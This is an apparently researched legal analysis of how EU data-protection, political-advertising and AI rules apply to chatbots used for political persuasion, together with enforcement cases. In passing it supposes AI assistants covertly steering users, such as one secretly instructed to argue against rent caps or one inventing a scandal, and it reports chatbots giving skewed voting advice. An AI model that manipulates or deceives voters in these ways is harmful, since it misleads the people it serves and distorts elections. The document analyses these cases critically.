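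The requirement to collect data directly may benefit large parties. Van Drunen worries that small parties cannot build their own lists, and that parties for ethnic or religious minorities, of which the Netherlands has several, will find it harder to reach their voters. In Hungary, Liberties had already seen large-scale advertising to recruit followers for political channels and collect their data. Meta did not treat these ads as political.

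Much of the damage to transparency came from decisions that the law did not require. Google did not have to delete its archive, Hungary could have appointed an authority, and the Commission could have opened the European archive sooner. Bressanelli and Bernardi list five problems: the delayed archive, uneven supervision, the broad definition of political advertising, the overlap with other digital laws, and the unclear duties of influencers. They recommend that political advertisements that run despite a platform's ban should go into the European archive. That would have made many of the Hungarian advertisements public without loosening any limit on personal data.

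The archive would not include the email to Anna. Under Recital 24, a party's in-house work is subject only to the targeting part of the regulation, so a party whose own staff use a language model to write emails does not have to submit them to the archive. The party must still meet the conditions of Article 18 and tell each recipient how it selected them. If it does neither, the data-protection authority will probably find out only if a recipient complains or the authority inspects the party's files.

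## How the rules apply when a chatbot does the persuading

If Anna tells the center-right campaign's chatbot that she votes Green but distrusts the candidate on night buses, the campaign has better evidence of her politics than the file it bought, and the chatbot can use that evidence in its next sentence. Legislators wrote the GDPR and the Political Advertising Regulation mainly for databases and advertisements, and it is often unclear how these laws apply to such a conversation.

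Four invented cases cover most of the ways in which a chatbot might help to persuade her:

- The campaign runs a canvassing chatbot and gives it Anna's record from the voter file, including the 80% estimate that she leans toward the Greens.
- A general assistant that Anna uses for everyday tasks keeps notes on past chats and leans to one side on housing policy.
- A company pays for an advertisement beside the assistant's answers.
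- An anonymous operator abroad downloads an open model, one that anybody can run on their own computers, and uses it to argue with residents from fake social media accounts.

The table applies the same five questions to each case under EU law. "Open" marks points on which the law is unsettled.

| | Canvassing chatbot | Assistant with a memory | Advertisement beside a chat | Anonymous operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
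| Who is the controller? | The party | The company offering the assistant | The same company, plus the advertiser for data it supplies | The operator |
| Does it process political opinion data? | Yes | Yes, once Anna reveals her politics | Yes, if the chat it draws on reveals her politics | Yes, if it can identify the people it answers |
| Which exception could apply? | Explicit consent. Open: whether a frequent user becomes a party's "regular contact" | Explicit consent. Open: how a company should obtain it in a chat | Explicit consent | The exception for data made public, for open posts only |
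| Is the output a political advertisement? | Almost certainly | Not if the lean is accidental. Open: if the company designed it | Only if the advertisement itself is political | Probably, if the operator designed it to sway a vote |
| Who could stop it? | The data-protection authority, or the model's supplier | The data-protection authority for the memory. Open: who for the lean | The data-protection authority, or the company through its own advertising rules | In practice, mostly the social media platform |

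### The party's canvassing chatbot

The party decides why and how the chatbot uses Anna's record, so it is the controller. The supplier of the language model is normally a processor. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* does not apply to content that the company handles for business customers, such as those who build products on its models; separate agreements govern that content. A supplier that used the party's chats for its own purposes, such as training a model, would become a controller for that use.

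The voter file is the easiest part of the case to decide. The party may not use the purchased record or the estimate to target Anna online, so it has to run the chatbot without the file.

A campaign may also have trouble finding a supplier. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit public-facing campaign chatbots, individualized campaign messages, and using its services to decide which voter should receive which message. The rules bind all users, not just official campaigns, and they apply even if a person checks each message before it goes out. Campaign staff may still use the models for internal memos, research, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

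These restrictions are broader than the GDPR because they prohibit even a campaign chatbot that has no personal data. They are also easier to escape, since a party can run an open model on its own servers, where no supplier can refuse it service. OpenAI can also change the restrictions at any time.

### What Anna tells the chatbot herself

Suppose the party deletes the file and puts the chatbot on its website, where it greets every visitor the same way. Anna types, "I vote Green. Why should I vote for you?" The chatbot chooses arguments suited to a Green voter, and the party deletes the chat when she leaves.

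The GDPR's definition of processing sets no minimum time for keeping data, so the GDPR still applies if the party can identify Anna, for instance because she logged in. If the party can't identify her by any means reasonably likely to be used, her remark is not personal data. If she runs a model on her own laptop, no company receives the remark.

The party needs an exception under Article 9(2) of the GDPR to process an identifiable user's political opinions. It can't simply argue that it needed the user's remark to answer her question, because necessity for a contract is a legal ground under Article 6 but not an exception under Article 9(2). General assistants have this problem too. OpenAI gives performance of a contract as its ground for processing prompts to produce a response, and its European policy names no Article 9 exception for political opinions in those prompts.

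The exception for data "manifestly made public" does not cover private chats either, because *Meta Platforms* requires that a person deliberately show the information to the general public. Anna might meet that test by posting a link to the conversation on an open profile, but not by sending it to one friend. A leak would not count. Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA found that six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers, software that reports people's online activity to other companies (Rijo, 2026, *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*). A title such as "Why I am leaving the Greens" would reveal an opinion that Anna never chose to publish.

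That leaves explicit consent. When she writes "I vote Green", she states her vote without agreeing to any use of it. Consent must be informed and specific, and Article 9 requires it to be explicit, so a controller can't infer it just from the fact that she kept typing. This holds even though one could argue that she has asked for this use, since her question makes no sense unless the chatbot takes her vote into account. She probably does want it to, and a volunteer at her door would do the same without hesitation.

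A party can solve this by asking before the chat begins, "This chatbot belongs to our campaign. May it use what you say about your politics to answer you?" Anna must be free to refuse, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Her consent covers only her own data. If she mentions that her brother votes for the far right, he has not consented to the use of that information, and none of the exceptions obviously applies.

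The strict reading is awkward for a general assistant, because the company would need explicit consent before a user could safely mention politics, even if she raised the subject herself. The Digital Omnibus is unlikely to fix this. In the member states' May 2026 draft, the new exception for sensitive data in AI systems expressly excluded data collected through prompts (Barczentewicz, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Barczentewicz thinks the draft gives privacy regulators too much power, but on this point it would leave Article 9 unchanged.

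### When consent may not be enough for a party

The Political Advertising Regulation bans profiling that uses political opinions, even with the person's consent. If a political party's chatbot produces replies that count as targeted political advertisements, the party must therefore determine whether adapting those replies to a user who says "I vote Green" is profiling.

On a narrow reading, this is not profiling, because the chatbot answered what Anna said without evaluating or predicting anything about her. On a broad reading, it is, because a model that selects the arguments most likely to move a Green voter is making a prediction about Anna, even if it never writes the prediction down. It is also uncertain whether a reply in a conversation she started counts as "targeting", since the party did not pick her out.

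The broad reading would require a party's chatbot to ignore whatever voters told it about their politics, although human canvassers respond to such remarks all the time. This is a good reason to prefer the narrow reading when the chatbot is answering a voter directly. It is a weaker reason when the chatbot uses Anna's remarks to score how persuadable she is and then adjusts how hard it presses her. The European Data Protection Board is preparing guidelines on permitted personalization that could distinguish between these two uses.

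### What purpose limitation forbids afterwards

Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a controller must collect data for specified purposes and not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the person gave the data, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect that person. For political opinions, the controller also needs an Article 9 exception that covers the new use.

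Anna agreed that the campaign could use her remarks to answer her. It must ask her again before copying "distrusts candidate, night buses" into the voter file, passing the remark to a consultancy, or sending her a tailored email the following week. A broad clause in the terms of service would not be enough, because explicit consent must be for specified purposes.

Companies find new uses for people's conversations with chatbots. Facebook changed its privacy policy so that it can use people's interactions with its AI to personalize what they see, including ads (Open Terms Archive, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). OpenAI pays contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's European policy discloses that it may use people's content to improve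 its models, on the ground of legitimate interest and with a way to opt out. But disclosure and legitimate interest satisfy only the ordinary rules, so using the political opinions in those chats still requires a separate exception.

Purpose limitation can also matter within a single conversation. Suppose Anna asks an assistant to help her write a complaint about her rent, and its operator has secretly instructed it to argue against rent caps when users mention rent. The operator is using her words for a purpose that nobody told her about, even if it stores nothing. An authority could treat this as a breach, but it would have to find the evidence in the operator's instructions to the model, since there would be no stored data to inspect.

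Purpose limitation does not protect people against open persuasion, such as by a chatbot that says it belongs to a campaign, obtains consent and then argues extremely well.

### The assistant that remembers and leans

In the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland, the controller for ChatGPT is OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary in Dublin. The company can accumulate a file on Anna's politics without the involvement of a political party or data broker, because ChatGPT's memory produces one as a by-product of ordinary use.

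An experiment at Google DeepMind shows one way of building such a memory. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 participants talk with a model about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, a model summarized the conversations after each day, and the researchers put the updated summary into the chatbot's instructions for the next day. A second group's chatbot received a summary of answers to a questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. For Anna, the first method might produce "rents her flat, cycles to work, signed the rent-cap petition". The GDPR covers this plain-language profile like any other.

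The experiment was about personal advice, not politics. Repeated use affected how competent, useful and close people found the chatbot more than personalization did. But the two personalized groups sought advice and shared information differently from the third group. So a chatbot's memory records what people have said and may also affect how much they later disclose.

OpenAI bases personalization partly on contract and partly on legitimate interest. Users can delete individual memories, and the company says it removes deleted data within 30 days unless it has legal, security or similar reasons to keep it longer. The policy contains no special rule for political opinions in memory. The missing Article 9 exception matters more for memory than for a single answer, because the company keeps the opinion and uses it again months later. OpenAI could ask for explicit consent when a user turns memory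 on, or instruct the model not to record anyone's politics.

Neither step would correct the assistant's slant. If the assistant presents one side of the housing debate more favorably to everyone, the slant doesn't depend on Anna's data, and deleting what it remembers about her changes only the examples it uses. Data-protection law barely covers this kind of slant.

The Political Advertising Regulation might apply to a chatbot's political lean, depending on how the lean arose. A lean that came from training by accident is not an advertisement, because nobody designed it to influence a vote. If a party paid for it, it clearly is an advertisement and needs a label. The case is harder when a company tilts its own assistant for its own political reasons. The assistant's messages could count as in-house political advertising, but the definition was written for campaigns, and it is uncertain whether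 it fits thousands of different answers to users' questions.

### Advertisements beside a chat

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced their launch in 31 European countries that August. Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026) reports that they were available in 89 countries by late October. The ads appear below answers for users of the free version and of Go, the cheapest paid plan.

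OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, exclude advertisements for or against candidates, parties and public policies, as well as advertisements from government bodies. So the company that wants to build on the airfield could not use chatbot advertisements to campaign for its plan. The question about personal data remains, though, because a bicycle shop's advertisement can also depend on what Anna has said.

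Under OpenAI's European policy, personalized advertisements draw on past chats and need the user's consent. Generic advertisements draw on the current chat, location, time of day and device type, with legitimate interest as the legal basis. Personalized advertisements are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that relying on legitimate interest reflects OpenAI's own view of the law, which no authority or court had endorsed.

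If the current chat reveals a political opinion, legitimate interest is not a sufficient legal basis. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by keeping advertisements away from politics, but its documents describe that limit differently. *Ads in ChatGPT* tells users that no advertisements will appear near politics. The more detailed *Ad policies* exclude chats involving political advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilization, but add that "a passing reference alone does not necessarily make a conversation ineligible". Anna might write, "I'm a Green voter and want to sell my car. Which bicycle should I buy?" She mentions her politics only in passing, so an advertisement could follow, even though one such remark can bring the chat within Article 9 under the EU rulings.

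The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably recognize sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Filtering also creates a legal complication, because a system that keeps advertisements out of political chats has to examine every chat for politics, which is itself a use of the data the filter is meant to protect.

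Outside measurements are weak evidence of how well the filter works. Search Engine Journal reported that SE Ranking, a company that sells advertisement tracking, found an advertisement rate of 28.76% for prompts in its "News & Politics" group. But many of those prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the data could not show whether advertisements appeared in conversations that OpenAI's rules protect. In 54.2% of cases in that group, the advertisement was no closer to its own prompt than to a random one, so most were poorly matched to the conversation.

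Advertisers may bring their own data, and OpenAI offers "custom audiences" to help them reach particular customers. OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, the contract covering such data, makes OpenAI an independent controller of what it receives and bars advertisers from supplying audience names or tags that reveal or imply sensitive categories. An audience named "Green voters" would break this rule, though the same people would be harder to detect if the audience were named "Group 7".

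Meta uses chats to choose advertisements that appear outside the chat. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use interactions with its AI features to personalize content and advertisements on its platforms. A person who chats about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. Meta says it does not use conversations about political views, religion, health or several other sensitive topics to show people advertisements.

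That promise covers only advertisements. Meta's announcement makes none about posts and videos, which could matter more politically because a feed can influence opinions without anyone paying for it. Meta does not use chats this way in the EU, the UK or South Korea, Zoltan reports, and users elsewhere have no setting to prevent it. Meta has said it hopes to offer the feature everywhere. If the feature came to the EU, the Digital Services Act's ban on selecting advertisements by political opinion would apply to Facebook and Instagram.

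It is less clear that the same ban covers ChatGPT. The Digital Services Act applies the ban to online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public, and a private chat is not spread to the public. If OpenAI accepted political advertisements in Europe, the stricter conditions of the Political Advertising Regulation would apply even if the ban did not.

According to Zoltan, Microsoft's Copilot shows advertisements based on the current chat and, if the user allows it, on chat history and memories. Google's Gemini app had no advertisements in early December 2026, but Google was recruiting someone to introduce them. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant Claude free of advertising.

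OpenAI says advertisers have no influence on ChatGPT's answers. Zoltan advises readers to treat this as a promise, because outsiders can't check it. If a party paid to change an answer about rents, the paid passage would be a political advertisement without the label that EU law requires.

### The anonymous operator

On paper, almost all of these rules apply to the foreign operator. The GDPR very likely covers it even though it is abroad, because tracking residents' posts to argue with them is a way of monitoring their behavior.

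This is also the only one of the four cases where the exception for data made public could help the operator. If Anna writes "I vote Green" on an open profile, she has probably published her opinion deliberately, so Article 9 does not stop the operator from reading it and replying. The operator would still need a legal ground under Article 6 and would have to tell her how it was using her data. If it used her post to target her with political advertising, it would also need her explicit consent, which an operator using fake accounts will not ask for.

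The Political Advertising Regulation also restricts foreign sponsorship. In the three months before an election or referendum, advertising companies may provide political advertising services only to sponsors who are, broadly, EU citizens, residents with a right to vote, or organizations established in the EU and not controlled from outside it. This restriction does not stop an operator who writes posts with an AI model and publishes them from fake accounts, because that operator does not need an advertising company.

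An authority can't impose a fine on someone it can't locate. The model's developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, and OpenAI's ban on campaign chatbots doesn't cover other developers' models. The social media platform can delete the accounts involved. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, but they detect coordinated accounts by their behavior, so a limit on political data does little to help.

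### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems whether or not they use personal data. It could therefore apply to the leaning assistant and the anonymous operator in ways that the GDPR can't. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, changed part of its timetable.

| Provision | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Bans harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
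| Article 50(1) | Requires systems to make clear that people are dealing with AI | August 2, 2026 |
| Annex III, point 8(b) | Classes systems meant to influence votes as high-risk | December 2, 2027 |

Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system only if it meets several conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
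3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A canvassing chatbot that says whom it works for and makes accurate arguments does not meet the first condition, however persuasive it is. A chatbot that invents a scandal about the Greens probably does. The secretly instructed assistant is harder to classify because it hides its aim but may say nothing false.

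The last condition is the hardest to apply to politics. If a deceptive chatbot gets Anna to vote for the center-right, it is difficult to say what harm she has suffered, or how much harm her one vote does to anyone else. Recital 29 mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests "in particular", which suggests the legislators were thinking mainly of scams and self-harm. Those two words leave room to argue that corrupting an election also harms a group of people, but the article doesn't settle the point. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, so authorities may hesitate to apply it to a political case while its meaning is uncertain.

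The 2026 amendments did not clarify this. They lengthened the list of banned practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The two additions cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, and both apply from December 2, 2026, as Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS explains.

Annex III fits campaigns better. Point 8(b) covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans canvassing routes. The point covers the party's chatbot and the model that writes Anna's emails. It covers a general assistant only if the provider intends it to influence votes, so an accidental political lean falls outside this rule too.

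High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible and register the system in an EU database. For this category, the provider checks its own compliance without outside approval. The logs could help a data-protection authority find out what a chatbot did with voters' remarks, but they would also be a new store of political opinions.

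The amendments delayed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reported. The new date falls after France's next presidential election. The delay was not a concession to political parties, since it applies to this class of high-risk systems generally, including those used in hiring, education and credit.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, also lets more companies use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This covers bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights or leads to unlawful discrimination. It might allow a company to test whether its assistant gives worse help to people with certain political opinions. It is less likely to cover a study of whether the assistant favors one party, which auditors can carry out with invented users.

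According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also give a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI. This could make it easier to act against a large general assistant used in every member state, but the AI Office could still act only if the assistant had broken a rule.

The disclosure duty in Article 50 was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm COBALT confirms. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The canvassing chatbot must therefore not pose as a volunteer, and every reply from the operator's fake residents breaks the rule. But Article 50 does not require a chatbot to tell Anna who is paying for it, which side it favors or what information it has stored about her.

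## What data-protection authorities have enforced

On September 24, 2026, Berlin's data-protection authority closed four of the complaints that noyb had filed over Facebook advertising in the 2021 German federal election. It found that the Christian Democrats (CDU), the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left had broken the GDPR by choosing recipients according to their political interests. The campaign in Anna's case did much the same, except that the German parties relied on Facebook to infer those interests and did not write a separate message for each reader.

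### The Berlin decisions

The cases began in 2021, when the satirical late-night show *ZDF Magazin Royale* asked viewers to install a browser extension that logged the political advertisements Facebook showed them and data on how the parties had targeted them. A person who complains under the GDPR has to show that someone misused her own data, but public advertisement archives do not show which individuals received an advertisement. With the viewers' logs, noyb could link particular advertisements to particular people. It filed its complaints on March 21, 2023, against the four parties, as well as the far-right AfD and the small Ecological Democratic Party.

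The authority's spokesman explained the findings to the news site netzpolitik.org. *Politisches Microtargeting von vier Parteien war rechtswidrig* (Rochel, 2026) reports that the parties had targeted people by their presumed political opinions, which meant processing specially protected data without explicit consent. The authority also criticized both the parties and Meta for telling users too little about what happened to their data. According to noyb, the authority found no other legal basis for the targeting.

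Each party received a reprimand, a formal statement that it had broken the law, but no fine and no ban on repeating the practice. Rijo (2026), in *Berlin finds CDU, SPD, Greens and Left broke GDPR with Facebook targeting*, calls a reprimand the mildest corrective measure an authority can take under the GDPR.

The authority's reasoning is not public, because noyb released only the first page of each letter, and each page ends just as the authority begins to set out the facts. Outsiders therefore cannot check which interests the authority counted as political. That matters for the next case, because a party that selects fans of a right-wing band will say that it selected them for their taste in music. Rijo points out that the word "reprimand" does not appear on the released pages. The evidence for that sanction is noyb's summary, though Rochel also reports it. In the published part of the CDU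 letter, the authority found a breach in the processing of "your personal data", meaning the complainant's, and not in the party's advertising as a whole.

The decisions came three and a half years after the complaints, and the letters came five years to the day after the broadcast. The day before the February 2025 federal election, noyb reported that the parties were still microtargeting and that no authority had decided any of the cases. According to the log in noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, the authority confirmed receipt of the complaint against the Left in April 2023. The next three entries, up to March 2026, are all requests from noyb for news.

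The case against the AfD is still open. The party refused to answer questions and went to court to contest the authority's power to investigate it. In March 2026, Berlin's administrative court ordered it to hand over the information. The AfD appealed, and by late October the case was before the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg. The AfD is therefore the only one of the five parties under investigation in Berlin with no finding against it, though the other four decisions were not final at that point.

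### The European Commission's posts on X

The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, had decided a similar case almost two years earlier. In 2023 the European Commission wanted the Netherlands to support its proposed regulation on child sexual abuse material, which critics call "chat control" because it could let authorities read private messages. The Commission paid to promote posts on X to Dutch users, excluding those interested in keywords that included "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland", "Vox", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian".

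According to noyb, which complained on behalf of a user, the Commission used these keywords as proxies for political views, aiming to reach liberal and left-wing users while avoiding conservatives. An advertiser that excludes the names of Marine Le Pen, Giorgia Meloni and two far-right parties is sorting people by politics, however many it misclassifies. Someone may, for example, follow news about Le Pen because he dislikes her.

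The Commission argued that the public interest justified any such processing, because the Treaty on European Union authorizes it to spread political information. heise online's *Advertising for chat control* reported that the Supervisor rejected this argument. The Supervisor found that a general authority to inform the public was not a legal basis for microtargeting, and that the Commission had not obtained the complainant's explicit consent. The Spanish Constitutional Court had a similar objection to a law that relied on the "public interest" without specifying why political parties needed the data.

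The Supervisor also held that the Commission was a controller and fully liable for the targeting, although it took place on X. This is probably the most useful part of the decision for later cases, because a campaign that tells a platform or an AI supplier whom to persuade cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the data with that company. The platform may be responsible as well, and noyb filed a separate complaint against X with the Dutch authority in December 2023.

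noyb's *C073-01 European Commission* dates the complaint to November 16, 2023, and the decision to December 13, 2024, so this case took 13 months. The sanction was again a reprimand. The Supervisor considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had already stopped. Four days after the decision, noyb sent the Berlin authority a link to it. The Berlin letters followed 21 months later.

### The British cases after Cambridge Analytica

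The ICO worked faster and imposed fines, but few were for using people's political opinions. In October 2018 it fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998, which still applied because the conduct predated the GDPR. The ICO found that between 2007 and 2014 Facebook had let app developers collect people's information without clear enough consent, including information about people who had never used the app but had a friend who did. The GDPR would have allowed a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or about $1.6 billion based on Facebook's 2017 turnover. Facebook appealed, then settled in 2019 and paid the fine without admitting liability.

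A smaller case was closer to political profiling. Lifecycle Marketing, which ran a pregnancy-advice service called Emma's Diary, sold records on more than a million people for the Labour Party to use in the 2017 general election. Labour used the records to send letters to mothers in marginal constituencies about its plans to protect children's centers. The mothers had signed up for advice and free samples, and the company had not told them that a party might receive their details. The ICO fined the company £140,000 in August 2018. Although the data did not reveal how a woman voted, knowing that she had a young child was enough for Labour to choose her as a recipient and decide what the letter would be about.

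The ICO also fined both of the main campaigns to leave the EU. Vote Leave paid £40,000 for sending almost 200,000 text messages without proof that the recipients had consented. Leave.EU received fines totaling £60,000 over mass emails, and an insurance company linked to it received another £60,000. These penalties came under separate electronic marketing rules, which require consent regardless of what the sender knows about the recipient.

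The prosecution of SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, arose from a request by David Carroll, an American academic, for the data the company held on him. He was dissatisfied with its answer, and the ICO ordered the company to comply. It did not, and in January 2019 it pleaded guilty to disobeying the order. By then the business had collapsed, so the conviction could not change how it treated anyone's data.

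The ICO achieved a larger practical change without a fine than any of the fines produced. Its audit of Britain's main parties found that the Conservatives had bought estimates of the ethnic origin and religion of about 10 million voters, derived from their names. The Information Commissioner told a parliamentary committee in January 2021 that the party had lacked a legal basis for this and had deleted the estimates.

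### Fines against parties in Germany and Italy

Authorities can fine parties under the GDPR, and the Berlin authority fined a CDU district association €65,000 over a printed letter from the same 2021 campaign. According to Particle News' *Berlin CDU District Faces €65,000 Data Fine Over 2021 Campaign Mailing*, the association took addresses from the population register and passed them to an advertising company, which mailed a letter promoting the candidate Thomas Heilmann. The authority objected that the letter misleadingly appeared to carry endorsements sent directly by well-known people. The association has contested the fine, so it is not yet binding.

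The authority fined a local branch €65,000 for sending a misleading letter to registered addresses, but only reprimanded four national parties for advertising based on presumed political opinions. The difference looks odd. The authority may have had good reasons for it, but outsiders can't assess them because its reasoning in the Facebook cases is unpublished.

Italy's data-protection authority fined the association behind Rousseau, the Five Star Movement's online voting platform, €50,000 in April 2019. The platform's security was too weak to protect votes, and its administrators could have traced votes to the members who cast them. The authority was protecting opinions that members had recorded themselves, and the case did not concern persuasion.

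### The Dutch test of chatbots

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four AI chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer before the parliamentary election of October 29, 2025. These two established Dutch websites match users' answers on policy questions with the parties' positions. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) identified the chatbots as ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok.

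The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to *AP warns* (2025) by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The PVV came first in about 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%. According to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025), the AP thought the chatbots were drawing right-leaning users to the PVV and left-leaning users to GroenLinks-PvdA, so voters closer to one of the many other parties often received the wrong match.

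This is nearly the opposite of personalized persuasion, because a system that tailored its advice well would have separated the voters that these chatbots lumped together. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, notes that the AP did not consider the bias deliberate. But unintentional bias can still mislead voters who ask AI for advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

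The AP published its results eight days before the vote and warned people not to use chatbots as voting aids. Its deputy head, Monique Verdier, said they "consistently fail", according to The Jakarta Post's *Don’t ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). The authority did not base the warning on misuse of personal data. Security Management's *AP waarschuwt* reported that it wanted to identify problems early and argued that AI systems that give voting advice should have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When those requirements start to apply in December 2027, a company could still argue that it never meant its general assistant to be a voting aid.

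Unlike the sanctions in the other cases, a warning reaches voters before an election, but it places no obligation on the companies. No data-protection authority in these cases has imposed a sanction for personalized AI persuasion.

### Delays and sanctions compared

| Who | Conduct | When it happened | Decision | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU, SPD, Greens, Left | Facebook advertisements aimed by political interest | 2021 | September 2026 | Reprimands, according to noyb |
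| European Commission | Promoted posts on X that excluded users by political proxies | 2023 | December 2024 | Reprimand |
| Facebook | Letting apps collect data without clear enough consent | 2007–2014 | October 2018 | £500,000 |
| Lifecycle Marketing | Selling parents' data for Labour's campaign | 2017 | August 2018 | £140,000 |
| Vote Leave | Text messages without proof of consent | 2016 | March 2019 | £40,000 |
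| Austrian Post | Party-affinity scores for named people | 2017–2019 | October 2019, final in June 2026 | €13 million, reduced from €18 million |
| Four chatbots tested in the Netherlands | Skewed voting advice | 2025 | October 2025 | None; public warning to voters |

Authorities issued reprimands in the two cases where they found that someone had used political opinions to target messages. The largest fine went to a company that sold the scores to advertisers.

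The speed of enforcement seems to depend more on the authority and its opponent than on the complexity of the law. The ICO fined Lifecycle Marketing about a year after the election in which Labour used the data. The Berlin authority took three and a half years, even though it had evidence from individual users and the legal question was simply whether anyone had consented.

### Whether a late reprimand changes anything

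The complaint that enforcement is slow and mild is correct for conduct that is already over. Facebook helped the party reach likely supporters in September 2021. The authority wrote to the party five years and one federal election later, and the letter cost the party nothing. A campaign manager who had known this in advance would probably have had no reason to act differently.

noyb puts more weight on what comes next. Max Schrems said the cases "may be more about future compliance than fines", and his colleague Felix Mikolasch welcomed them for putting all parties on the same footing. There is a legal basis for this hope. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, authorities take earlier infringements into account when they set a fine, so a party that repeats the practice after a reprimand has a worse record and a weaker excuse. Parties can also no longer treat it as an open question whether they are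 responsible for guesses that Facebook made. That matters to a party's lawyers, who may block a plan that they would have let through in 2021.

There is little evidence that authorities' findings change conduct. The Conservatives deleted their estimates after the ICO's audit, which suggests some effect. But the Commission had stopped its campaign before the Supervisor decided, so publicity or the complaint itself may have been enough. The German parties carried on for almost two years after noyb complained, but no authority had yet found against them, so their behavior is little evidence of what a finding would do. By the 2025 election, some had turned to proxies such as musical taste. They may have been responding to the complaints, but Meta's removal of many political categories from its advertising tools in January 2022 explains the change at least as well.

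The next German campaigns also will not show whether the Berlin decisions stopped parties from targeting Facebook users by political interest, because Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU a year before those decisions. If parties no longer target users this way, the companies' withdrawal alone would explain it. Dachwitz's *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern* (2026), published three weeks before the letters, reports that the campaigns in eastern Germany appeared more varied without those advertisements, and that the platforms' recommendation algorithms, which reward populism, had become more important.

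The Berlin authority judged the four parties under the older law and has since gained more powers. It now supervises compliance with the EU's targeting rules by parties, politicians and advertising firms based in the city. According to its press release *Strengere Regeln für personalisierte politische Werbung im Internet* (BlnBDI, 2025), these rules can also cover personalized newsletters, and people and organizations have a separate right to report possible violations. An organization might therefore be able to report a practice without first finding a recipient who will complain about her own data. This could save the months that noyb spent on individual cases, but not the years that the authority then took to handle the complaints. The new rules will deter few campaigns if decisions still come after the following election.

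Targeting by an AI campaign would also be harder to prove. The viewers' browser extension could record the targeting because Facebook disclosed some of it with each advertisement. If a language model writes Anna an email, she can keep the email, but it does not show the 80% estimate or the instructions the campaign gave the model. She has a right under the GDPR to ask for the data the campaign holds on her, as Carroll asked SCL Elections. If the campaign refuses, the authority has to demand the file, and the AfD has shown that a party can contest such a demand until after the next election.

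## What election authorities have enforced

Election authorities usually regulate campaign spending, the labeling of campaign material, the timing of advertising and, in some countries, false claims. Few have power over voters' data, which most legislatures have left to data-protection authorities. Britain's Electoral Commission is typical. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has much wider powers, and in 2026 it banned AI companies from letting their chatbots recommend candidates.

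### Vote Leave and BeLeave

On July 17, 2018, the Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU, £61,000. The case concerned advertising by AggregateIQ, the firm that had built lookalike audiences for Vote Leave on Facebook. Vote Leave could spend up to £7 million on the referendum, while BeLeave, a small youth campaign founded by a student, Darren Grimes, could spend up to £10,000. Vote Leave gave money to BeLeave, and such donations are legal, as The Conversation's *Brexit campaigners fined* points out.

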